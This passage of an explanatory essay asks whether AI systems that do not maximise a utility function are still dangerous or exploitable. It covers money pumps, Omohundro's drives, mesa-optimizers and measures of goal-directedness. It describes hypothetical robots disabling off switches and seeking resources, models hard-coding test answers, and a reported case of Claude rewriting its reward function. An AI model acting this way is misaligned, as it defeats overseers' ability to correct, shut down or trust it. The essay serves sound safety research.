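# Are AI systems that do not maximise a utility function still dangerous or exploitable?

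## Why would anyone expect advanced AI to maximise a utility function?

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an action, and ranks actions by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its classic foundation in 1944, and it remains the prevailing account of rational choice.

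Since 2007, several writers on AI safety have also used expected utility theory to predict how future AI systems will behave. They argue that an advanced system, whatever its design, will act as if it maximised expected utility, because any agent that does not can fall into a sure loss. They also argue that such a system will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, almost regardless of its goal. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument.

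### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a company or a program. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if it ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). If both hold, it is indifferent (A ∼ B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a view popular among economists treats preferences as mere dispositions to choose, while most philosophers treat them as judgements that explain choices. The first view is mostly enough for predictions about AI, since the aim is to foresee what a system would do if it had the choice.

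A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the numbers only represent a ranking, averaging them is meaningless. For example, a coin flip between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while a coin flip between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 preserves the ranking of the outcomes but raises the second average to 5, so the second coin flip now has the higher average.

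Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to determine how far apart outcomes are in utility, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had done earlier. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

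The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A ticket with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam therefore scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. That is less than Bangkok's 0.75, so the traveller keeps Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff were 80 per cent, she would take the ticket. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam scored 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would score 4, and she would make the same choices.

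### The four axioms and the representation theorem

The example so far has assumed that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived this from four conditions on preferences, called axioms. The list below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). In it, L, M and N are any lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N is the compound lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

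- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and "neither is better, and they are not equally good either" is never its answer.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Preferences do not run in a circle.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p, M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N. The traveller's 3/4 is such a probability. An agent breaks this axiom if it regards some outcome as so terrible that it would accept no risk of it, however small, for any gain.
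- Independence: for any p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers "Cardiff on heads, stay at home on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, stay at home on tails". What happens on tails is the same either way and should not matter.

By the representation theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one quantity. In the argument about AI, a maximiser is an agent whose choices some such function represents. Outcomes can be whole histories as well as things like holidays. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes and gives as an example the set of complete trajectories, each a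 full record of the world and the agent from the first step to the last.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to do any arithmetic. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes the procedure that people call maximising expected utility: assign a value to every outcome, assign a probability to each outcome given each available action, and always take the action with the highest average value. An agent that follows this procedure is a maximiser, and so is any agent that makes the same choices in some other way.

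Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of danger from advanced AI, illustrates the difference in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a hospital administrator named Robert. Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. His many options include a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000 and a liver transplant that saves one for $1 million. If he paid for the transplant and turned down the dialysis machine, he would save one person when a tenth of the money could have saved three. To avoid all such mistakes, he has to choose as if he had put a single price on a life, buying whatever costs less per life and refusing whatever costs more (leaving aside options too large for his remaining budget). Yet he may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never think of one. His choices may not even determine an exact price.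 If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then any price in that gap fits his choices equally well.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way to represent preferences. The argument about AI does not depend on the answer, because its conclusion is about behaviour.

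### The argument from exploitation

Whether an AI system maximises a utility function bears on two separate worries, that it may be exploitable and that it may be dangerous. A system is exploitable if a series of choices, each in line with its own preferences, can lead it to a loss. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, counts a system as exploited when it loses resources and gets no compensating benefit "according to its own values". A system is dangerous if it can do great harm, judged by the interests of everyone it affects. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a shopping program that any trader could talk out of its budget might threaten nobody. In Omohundro's argument, the danger comes from systems that have rid themselves of their exploitable habits.

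Omohundro had presented that argument at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) observed that researchers were building AI from neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, theorem provers and much else, and claimed that self-improvement would push all of these systems towards the same kind of rational agent. He saw that the axioms alone could not support this claim, because it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will happen to obey a particular list of axioms. It is easier to argue that disobeying them puts the system at a disadvantage, so he restated the axioms in terms of what he called vulnerabilities, places where a system uses up space, time, matter or energy and gains nothing by its own standards.

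The philosopher Adam Bales has since divided the argument into three premises, which he calls exploitability, avoidance and informativeness.

Exploitability is the claim that an agent that violates any of the four axioms could be offered a series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss. The standard example is circular preferences. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive round the bay, using up time and fuel, because each leg looks like an improvement. If a trader charges a small fee for each swap, the circle becomes a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off.

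Yudkowsky's version uses an example of inconsistent prices. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so if she likes apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges. Her trading is a dominated strategy, meaning that an available alternative is better in one respect she cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky treats such cases as illustrations of a large family of "coherence theorems", which all link avoiding dominated strategies to expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems*, a well-known reply, denies that any of the results usually cited establishes this link.

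Avoidance is the claim that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. Omohundro supported it by contrasting AI with animals. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution had never removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. Natural selection, like market competition, corrects only mistakes that are already harmful in the current environment. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that nobody had yet found, and would have a reason to remove them whenever the risk outweighed the effort of repair.

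Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, argues that self-modification is only one of the ways an AI system might become more coherent (conform more closely to the axioms). Suppose a system spends $150 on taxis between three cities and finishes where it began. Its programmers may notice the waste and fix it. A training process that rewards good results will weaken the habit. The system may itself recognise that it has lost money and change its behaviour. None of these corrections requires knowledge of decision theory, because the loss is obvious without it. The entry does not predict perfect coherence, which would take more computation than any real machine has. It claims that a violation simple enough for a human to predict should also be easy enough for the machine to remove. Yudkowsky therefore presents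 the maximiser as the default picture of a highly capable machine, approximately right and subject to special cases.

People still make this argument. Levine, for example, gives competition as one reason to expect agents that behave like maximisers. His second reason is that developers train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into the training. But he also notes that the trained system often does not adopt the reward as its own goal.

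The exploitability and avoidance premises together imply that advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms. By the representation theorem, it will then act as if it maximised expected utility. Bales's remaining premise, informativeness, is that knowing this helps people predict what the system will do. The conclusion follows without this premise, but would be of little use. Omohundro was confident that such predictions were possible, and told his audience to predict a rational agent's behaviour by looking for the action that most increases its expected utility. Critics answer that any behaviour fits some utility function.

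### From maximising to power-seeking

The argument so far allows for a maximiser whose only goal is to win at chess, an example Omohundro chose because it sounds harmless. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It would win 1,000 more games if it kept running and none once switched off, and there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off tonight. If the robot does nothing, its expected utility is 500. If it can disable the switch for certain, but would lose the time in which it would have won ten games, its expected utility is 990, so it disables the switch. No programmer gave it a goal of surviving, and nothing in the calculation is specific to chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the reasoning easily. An article in Scientific American makes the same point with a robot instructed only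 to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off.

The robot would also have reason to acquire resources, since more processors, energy and time would help it win more games. Most of the available matter and energy is in space, so Omohundro said of his chess machine, "The damn thing wants to build a spaceship". The same resources would help with proving theorems, making money or promoting peace, so *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) treats acquiring them as a subgoal that a very wide range of systems will share. Later writers call this pattern power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, options or influence because they help with many different goals. People are harmed as a side effect. If the robot's utility function counts only games won, taking a resource that somebody else needs does not lower its utility unless the owner can retaliate.

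He listed four such drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Self-preservation included a system's protection of its own utility function. An agent that loves books will resist an arsonist's attempt to make it want to burn them, because by its present preferences a future spent burning books is about as bad as possible. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately acquires a taste for revenge, and lets this be known, to deter attackers. He also did not think that restrictions on a system's access to its own code would hold for long, because a capable system that stood to gain by changing itself would treat them as a problem to solve.

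Drives in this sense are tendencies that an explicit goal to the contrary can override. A designer could write a limit on resource use into the utility function, although Omohundro expected the pressure to acquire more to persist even then. The abstract of his paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) describes possible outcomes ranging from a new era of peace and prosperity to "widespread destruction". He thought that designers still had the chance to choose what such machines would value and should choose with great care, but he did not conclude that the machines should not be built.

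## How does carrying out a program differ from pursuing a goal?

Omohundro's chess robot disables its off switch because it chooses the action with the best predicted result. Another machine might play equally good chess by looking up each position in an enormous table of moves. The table has no entry for off switches, so this machine does nothing about them. It is a program-executer, a system that carries out fixed or learned routines without choosing actions by their predicted results. A goal-directed system tends to bring about a certain result across many circumstances, and finds another way when something blocks the first.

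A system that carries out a program and one that pursues a goal can both be maximisers, because whether a system is a maximiser depends only on its choices. A chess player who followed a table that always listed the best move would maximise wins. The two kinds of system behave differently when circumstances change in a way that the table's author did not foresee.

### Adaptations and fitness

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides drew this distinction for living things, describing organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. Fitness is roughly success in passing on genes, and an adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors pass on theirs.

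Yudkowsky illustrated the idea in 2007 with taste buds. Sugar and fat were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and people who liked them left more descendants. In rich countries today, calories are plentiful and eating too many is harmful. If taste worked towards fitness, a person with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to enjoy lettuce and lose their taste for cheeseburgers. People still like cheeseburgers because their taste buds respond as they did when sugar and fat were scarce. Natural selection explains why this response exists, but the taste buds contain no record of that explanation.

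One defence of the older view is that organisms do maximise fitness, but act on expectations suited to an environment that no longer exists. This explains taste buds fairly well but contraception poorly, since people who use contraception know that it reduces how many children they have.

### The blue-minimising robot

The writer Scott Alexander applied the same idea to a machine in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). His robot has a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera round, and measures the colour of what it sees. If the blue component passes a threshold, it fires the laser at that part of the scene and then moves on. Anyone watching would say the robot's goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

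Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Destroying the projector would remove the blue, but the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, and it does the same on every later visit. Next he fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does not resist, although the lens will ruin its work. Afterwards it shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone.

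Alexander imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module knows what a projector is and can see that the shots are useless, but the firing routine takes no input from it, so the robot behaves as before. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its behaviour could still be described as pursuing a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve by adding terms until the formula matches every past observation but predicts nothing new. Any goal of removing blue things belonged to the people who built the robot, perhaps to fight an enemy in blue uniforms.

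A system can execute a program and pursue a goal at the same time. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions, yet people say without confusion that it was trying to win. "It executes instructions" describes how the machine works, while "it picks the move that leads to the strongest position" explains why it made one move and not another. Deep Blue's instructions generated possible continuations, scored the resulting positions and compared the scores. The blue robot's instructions, by contrast, contain no prediction of what a shot will achieve. Knowing that a system runs a program is therefore not enough to tell whether it pursues a goal; one also has to know what the program does.

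When nobody can read a system's program, the natural test of whether it is pursuing a goal is to change the circumstances and see whether it reaches the same result another way. Deep Blue passed this test only within chess. It looked for another attack if its opponent blocked one, but it would not have detected someone about to unplug it. Goal-directedness therefore comes in degrees, and a system can have it in one domain and lack it in others.

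A robot can fail the test and still have a goal. In the discussion below Alexander's post, one reader imagined a robot that chooses actions by their predicted results, but pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. This robot would also fire at the hologram on every visit. It has a goal and a bad model of the world, but from outside it looks just like Alexander's original, so an observer would have to know what the robot believes to tell them apart.

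### What reward leaves behind

The question is harder to answer for modern AI systems, because nobody writes their routines by hand. Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. Textbooks often describe the trained system as an agent that tries to maximise reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this description confuses what training selects for with what it produces.

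Turner asks the reader to imagine a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Those computations are about rubbish, not the button. If the robot later worked out how the button functions and could press it itself, doing so would train it to press the button and leave the rubbish lying about. Its current motivation to bin rubbish therefore gives it a reason not to press the button. Turner grants that training selects for high reward. But training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, and evolution selected for fitness without producing creatures whose goal is fitness.

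By his definition, a reward optimiser reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A system can cheat without meeting this definition. For example, a coding model that hard-codes the expected answers to its tests has found an unintended solution, but it may not be pursuing the reward signal itself. Anthropic gave its model Claude a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, ending with the chance to rewrite its own reward function. Claude rewrote the function in well under one per cent of some 33,000 trials.

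The online question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to this claim from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some methods are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the policy (a rule that assigns actions to situations) with the highest reward. Turner answers that such guarantees assume a learner that explores everything, including actions that would destroy a real robot, and he confines his argument mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly. He has also conceded that a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may be present early enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. By 2025 he thought reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still did not expect it to arise spontaneously.

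Even if Turner is right, the trained robot might still have a goal, such as getting rubbish into bins, and work hard and flexibly to achieve it. His argument is about which goal training produces, and doesn't show whether a system has learned a set of reflexes or a way of pursuing results.

### When training produces a planner

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for", if anything. People have optimised the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, for example, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition is stricter than the behavioural test because it depends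 on which algorithm the system is running. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

Their simplest example is a network that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so the training record can't show whether the network learned to reach doors or red things. A maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors would separate the two. If the network navigates skilfully to a red object, it is still competent but is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. It might also fail to reach either, which would suggest that it had learned something more like a routine.

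Why would training build a planner at all, when it could build a stock of good habits? For noughts and crosses it has no need to, since a few rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect the balance to shift as situations become more varied, and they offer a toy model of the shift. Measure the work of selecting good behaviour in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building an internal search that contributes x bits in every situation, and must divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

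(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 10 bits in each situation uses 400 of those bits. With ten situations, pure habit gives each one 1,000/10 = 100 bits, while the version with search gives 600/10 + 10 = 70. With a hundred situations, habit gives 10 and search gives 16. In this example, the version with search gives more bits per situation than pure habit once there are more than forty situations.

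Training that favours simple solutions can also favour planning. A general method for finding paths may take up less space than a list of the turns through one long maze, so training that favours short programs could produce a network able to solve any maze, even if it had only seen one. Predicting people may also require planning machinery, because people plan. A network that learns only to continue human writing can use a model of how a person gets from an aim to an action, and it might reuse that model to choose its own actions.

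Other pressures in training work against planners. Search takes time to run, so a penalty on running time favours habits that training has worked out in advance. Training also improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be no better than none. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger et al. (2019) call their model's simplifications questionable, and they did not think that any existing system had become a dangerous optimiser of this kind. They also suggested that a network without built-in search would probably have to learn something like it to play chess well. However, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) notes that the move-proposing network in DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go at a high level even without the search procedure that normally accompanied it.

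A single system can also have both habits and plans. In a later essay, *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander points out that evolution gave him hunger rather than a routine for opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, so he had to work out the fridge himself. Hunger is an adaptation that he executes, while the trip to the kitchen is a plan. He expects AI training to produce reflexes first and add a planner later. The planner would at first do worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to use it rarely. As the planner improved it would take over more, perhaps never completely, and the result might be a machine with something like weakness of will. This is speculation about how training unfolds, but it fits how the brain works, and it means that one part of a system could execute a program while another pursues a goal.

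### Putting a number on it

Several researchers have tried to replace these judgements with a calculation. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. A falling stone fails this standard, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it keeps the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

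Orseau and colleagues turn the idea into a contest between two families of explanation. They call a system a device if a direct mapping from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent (in a narrower sense than decision theory's) if a goal does. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the goal-based explanations, and D is the average under the device explanations. The method was tested on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device explanation was a table of responses to the last move and whatever was directly ahead. Each goal-based explanation was a mostly efficient route to one of the balloons.

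When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds that it was a device rather than an agent were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It did not count as an agent when it followed walls, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained everything it did, even though an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid the walls.

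The result depends on which explanations are compared. The triangle could have been classified as a device if it had been heading for a fifth object that was not on the list of goals. The comparison is also only between descriptions, without regard to inner workings. The paper counts AlphaGo's move-proposing network as a strong candidate for the goal-based description, even though the network only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is so much shorter than a list of its weights.

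MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. The supposed pursuer need not be perfect. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and β stands for competence. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The score is

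the average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n),

where n is the number of available actions and β takes whatever value predicts best.

In their example, a mouse must go left or right to reach some cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that direction a probability of 80 per cent, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible value for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utilities by ten does not change the score. A system scores zero for any outcome that it cannot affect.

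The score reflects behaviour only in the circumstances where the data was collected. In ordinary rooms the blue robot would score well for reducing blue, and only the hologram or the lens would show that it was not pursuing that goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest studying how a system responds to interventions. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes are measured. Any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the "goal" of doing what it does, so they warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

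Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They argue that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a margin. If a second mouse competes for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would probably accept this, since they call their own probability subjective. The criticism applies most strongly to a single score for how goal-directed a system is in general. It is weaker against a comparison between two stated goals, such as doors and red things,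 because one well-chosen maze can show which of them the system pursues.

### Tests on language models

A low score on a task may show only that a system is not very capable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. They estimate R* by testing the parts of the task separately. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choice gives 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 18, and the model manages 17, then it scores two thirds. A poor measurer can still score 1 by doing its best.

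In the spring of 2025, researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was inexact. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several readings, then measured each block once and built a poor pair of towers. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score measures a real trait. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model that has learned in training to keep its answers short may be pursuing that goal when it takes too few measurements.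 The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to applying the test of changed circumstances. In its experiments, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. So far, this is what one would expect of a system trying to reach the square.

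The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were steps towards it. In another maze, with two equally short paths, it collected a key that lay on one of them in about two thirds of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model learned an association in training, since in games a key usually means progress. If they are right, the detour is similar to the taste for sugar, though the model otherwise finds its way to the goal.

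To address the problem of the robot with a wrong picture of the world, the researchers also trained small networks called probes to read the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. The picture was blurred, but it usually showed the walker and the goal close to their true positions. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the maze that the probes recovered, so many of the errors seem to be sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture. The probes could also recover some of the model's moves in advance, getting the next five right in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

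This evidence is still correlational. The probes found a map in the model's internal activity, but Arghal and colleagues have not yet established that the model uses it to choose its moves. When they altered that activity at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, the model's choice of moves did not change. Altering all the layers at once had an effect, but only at the positions that encode the maze or just before the model states its move.

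## Which departures from expected utility can be exploited, and what do the theorems prove?

To exploit an AI system, a trader only needs to know which offers it will accept, not whether it pursues a goal or carries out a program. The exploitability premise is that violating any of the four axioms leaves an agent open to a sure loss. This is roughly true for transitivity and independence, depending on how the agent thinks about its later choices. Nobody has shown it for continuity. Completeness needs a separate money-pump argument, whose strength depends on how the agent chooses between options it cannot compare.

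The fullest defence of the premise is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which tries to build a money pump against violations of every axiom of expected utility theory. Gustafsson wants to show that rational people obey the axioms, not to predict what machines will do.

### Going round in a circle

Suppose an agent holds an apple. It prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and it cares only about which fruit it ends up with and how much money it has left. Each preference is strong enough to be worth a penny. A trader offers a banana in exchange for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then an apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts all three offers. It now has an apple again but three pence less, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

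The first published money pump, from 1955, works the same way. A professor has circular preferences among three job contracts, and a dean collects a bribe at each swap. In Gustafsson's retelling, each bribe is $20, so the professor pays $60 to return to the original contract.

People can come to have cyclic preferences for ordinary reasons. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. She has a sweet tooth, but when she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A committee that decides by majority vote can also have cyclic preferences, even when no member does. If a third of the members rank three plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to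 B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

A fair test of the agent's preferences has to give it full information, because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows something they don't, whatever their preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know every offer in advance, but this also gives the agent a way to avoid the loss.

### Looking ahead

The fruit trader's victim is short-sighted and judges each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever face. An agent that knows all the offers can start from the last one and work backwards. If it held the carrot, it would pay to get the apple back, so accepting the carrot would leave it with an apple and three pence less. It would rather stop at the banana. Accepting the banana would therefore leave it with a banana and a penny less, which it prefers to keeping its apple. So it buys the banana and refuses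 everything else, and the money pump fails.

This defence works only against that series of offers. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a trader who repeats an offer when the agent refuses it, up to three offers in all, and can thereby exploit an agent that looks ahead. But his argument relies on the questionable assumption that, even after making an irrational choice, the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally from then on.

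*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed the weak point by putting the payment first. The agent again starts with an apple and knows that the trader will make up to three offers. The trading ends as soon as the agent accepts one.

1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a carrot, free of charge.
3. Swap the apple for a banana, free of charge.

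If the agent reached the banana offer, it would accept, since it prefers bananas to apples. So when it is offered the carrot, it is really choosing between a carrot and a banana, and it would take the carrot. At the start, it is therefore really choosing between an apple less a penny and a carrot. It prefers apples to carrots by more than a penny, so it pays. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the apple without paying.

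Here the agent loses the penny because it looks ahead. It accepts the first offer, so the argument doesn't depend on how it would reason after a mistake. If its preferences still form a circle no matter how much money it has, a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars.

A pump of this kind would prove too much if it also worked against agents with faultless preferences. Suppose a trader offers an agent a pound, then another pound, and so on without end, but an agent that accepts every offer must hand back all the money and pay a penny more. Each pound looks worth taking, even to a utility maximiser. Gustafsson answers that an agent that looks ahead cannot be rationally required to accept every offer, because it would foresee the loss and refuse the first pound. He concedes that any agent facing this endless series has to pass up some sure gain. He therefore sees a sign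 of faulty preferences only when an agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

### Swapping lottery tickets

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that seem sensible but break independence, because something two options have in common affects which one the agent prefers. In one version, an agent prefers £1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of £5 million, because it does not want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million, because it will probably get nothing either way and so chooses the larger prize.

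No utility function fits both preferences. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. The preference for the certain million requires

u(£1m) > (10/11) × u(£5m),

and the preference for the 10 per cent chance requires

0.10 × u(£5m) > 0.11 × u(£1m).

Dividing the second line by 0.11 gives (10/11) × u(£5m) > u(£1m), which contradicts the first.

To turn the contradiction into a loss, the trader runs the lottery in two rounds. The agent has an 11 per cent chance of reaching the final round, where one ticket pays £1 million for certain and the other gives a 10/11 chance of £5 million. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, before the first round the first ticket gives an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and the second gives a 10 per cent chance of £5 million.

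The agent starts with the £1 million ticket. Before the draw it prefers the other ticket, so it pays a penny to swap. If it doesn't reach the final round, both tickets are worthless and it has wasted the penny. If it does, it prefers a certain million to a 10/11 chance of £5 million, so it pays another penny to swap back and ends up with its original ticket and two pence less. Either way it is worse off than if it had done nothing. Yudkowsky's essay *The Allais Paradox* gives a version of this example with a switch, a 34-sided die and a prize of $27,000.

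Again, only a short-sighted agent can be exploited this way. An agent that looks ahead would like to have the £5 million ticket, but it knows it would swap it back in the final round, so it has no reason to pay for the first swap.

Gustafsson's pump exploits that lack of trust. This time the agent starts with the £5 million ticket. If it reaches the final round, the trader will offer to exchange the ticket for a certain £1 million at no charge. Before the draw, the agent can pay a penny to cancel that later offer. The agent knows it would accept the exchange, so unless it pays, its ticket amounts to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Cancelling the offer gives it a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, which it prefers even at the price of a penny, so it pays. It could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

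A similar arrangement exploits the choices many people make in Allais's original example. The first choice is between £1 million for certain and a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, and the same people often take the chance of £5 million.

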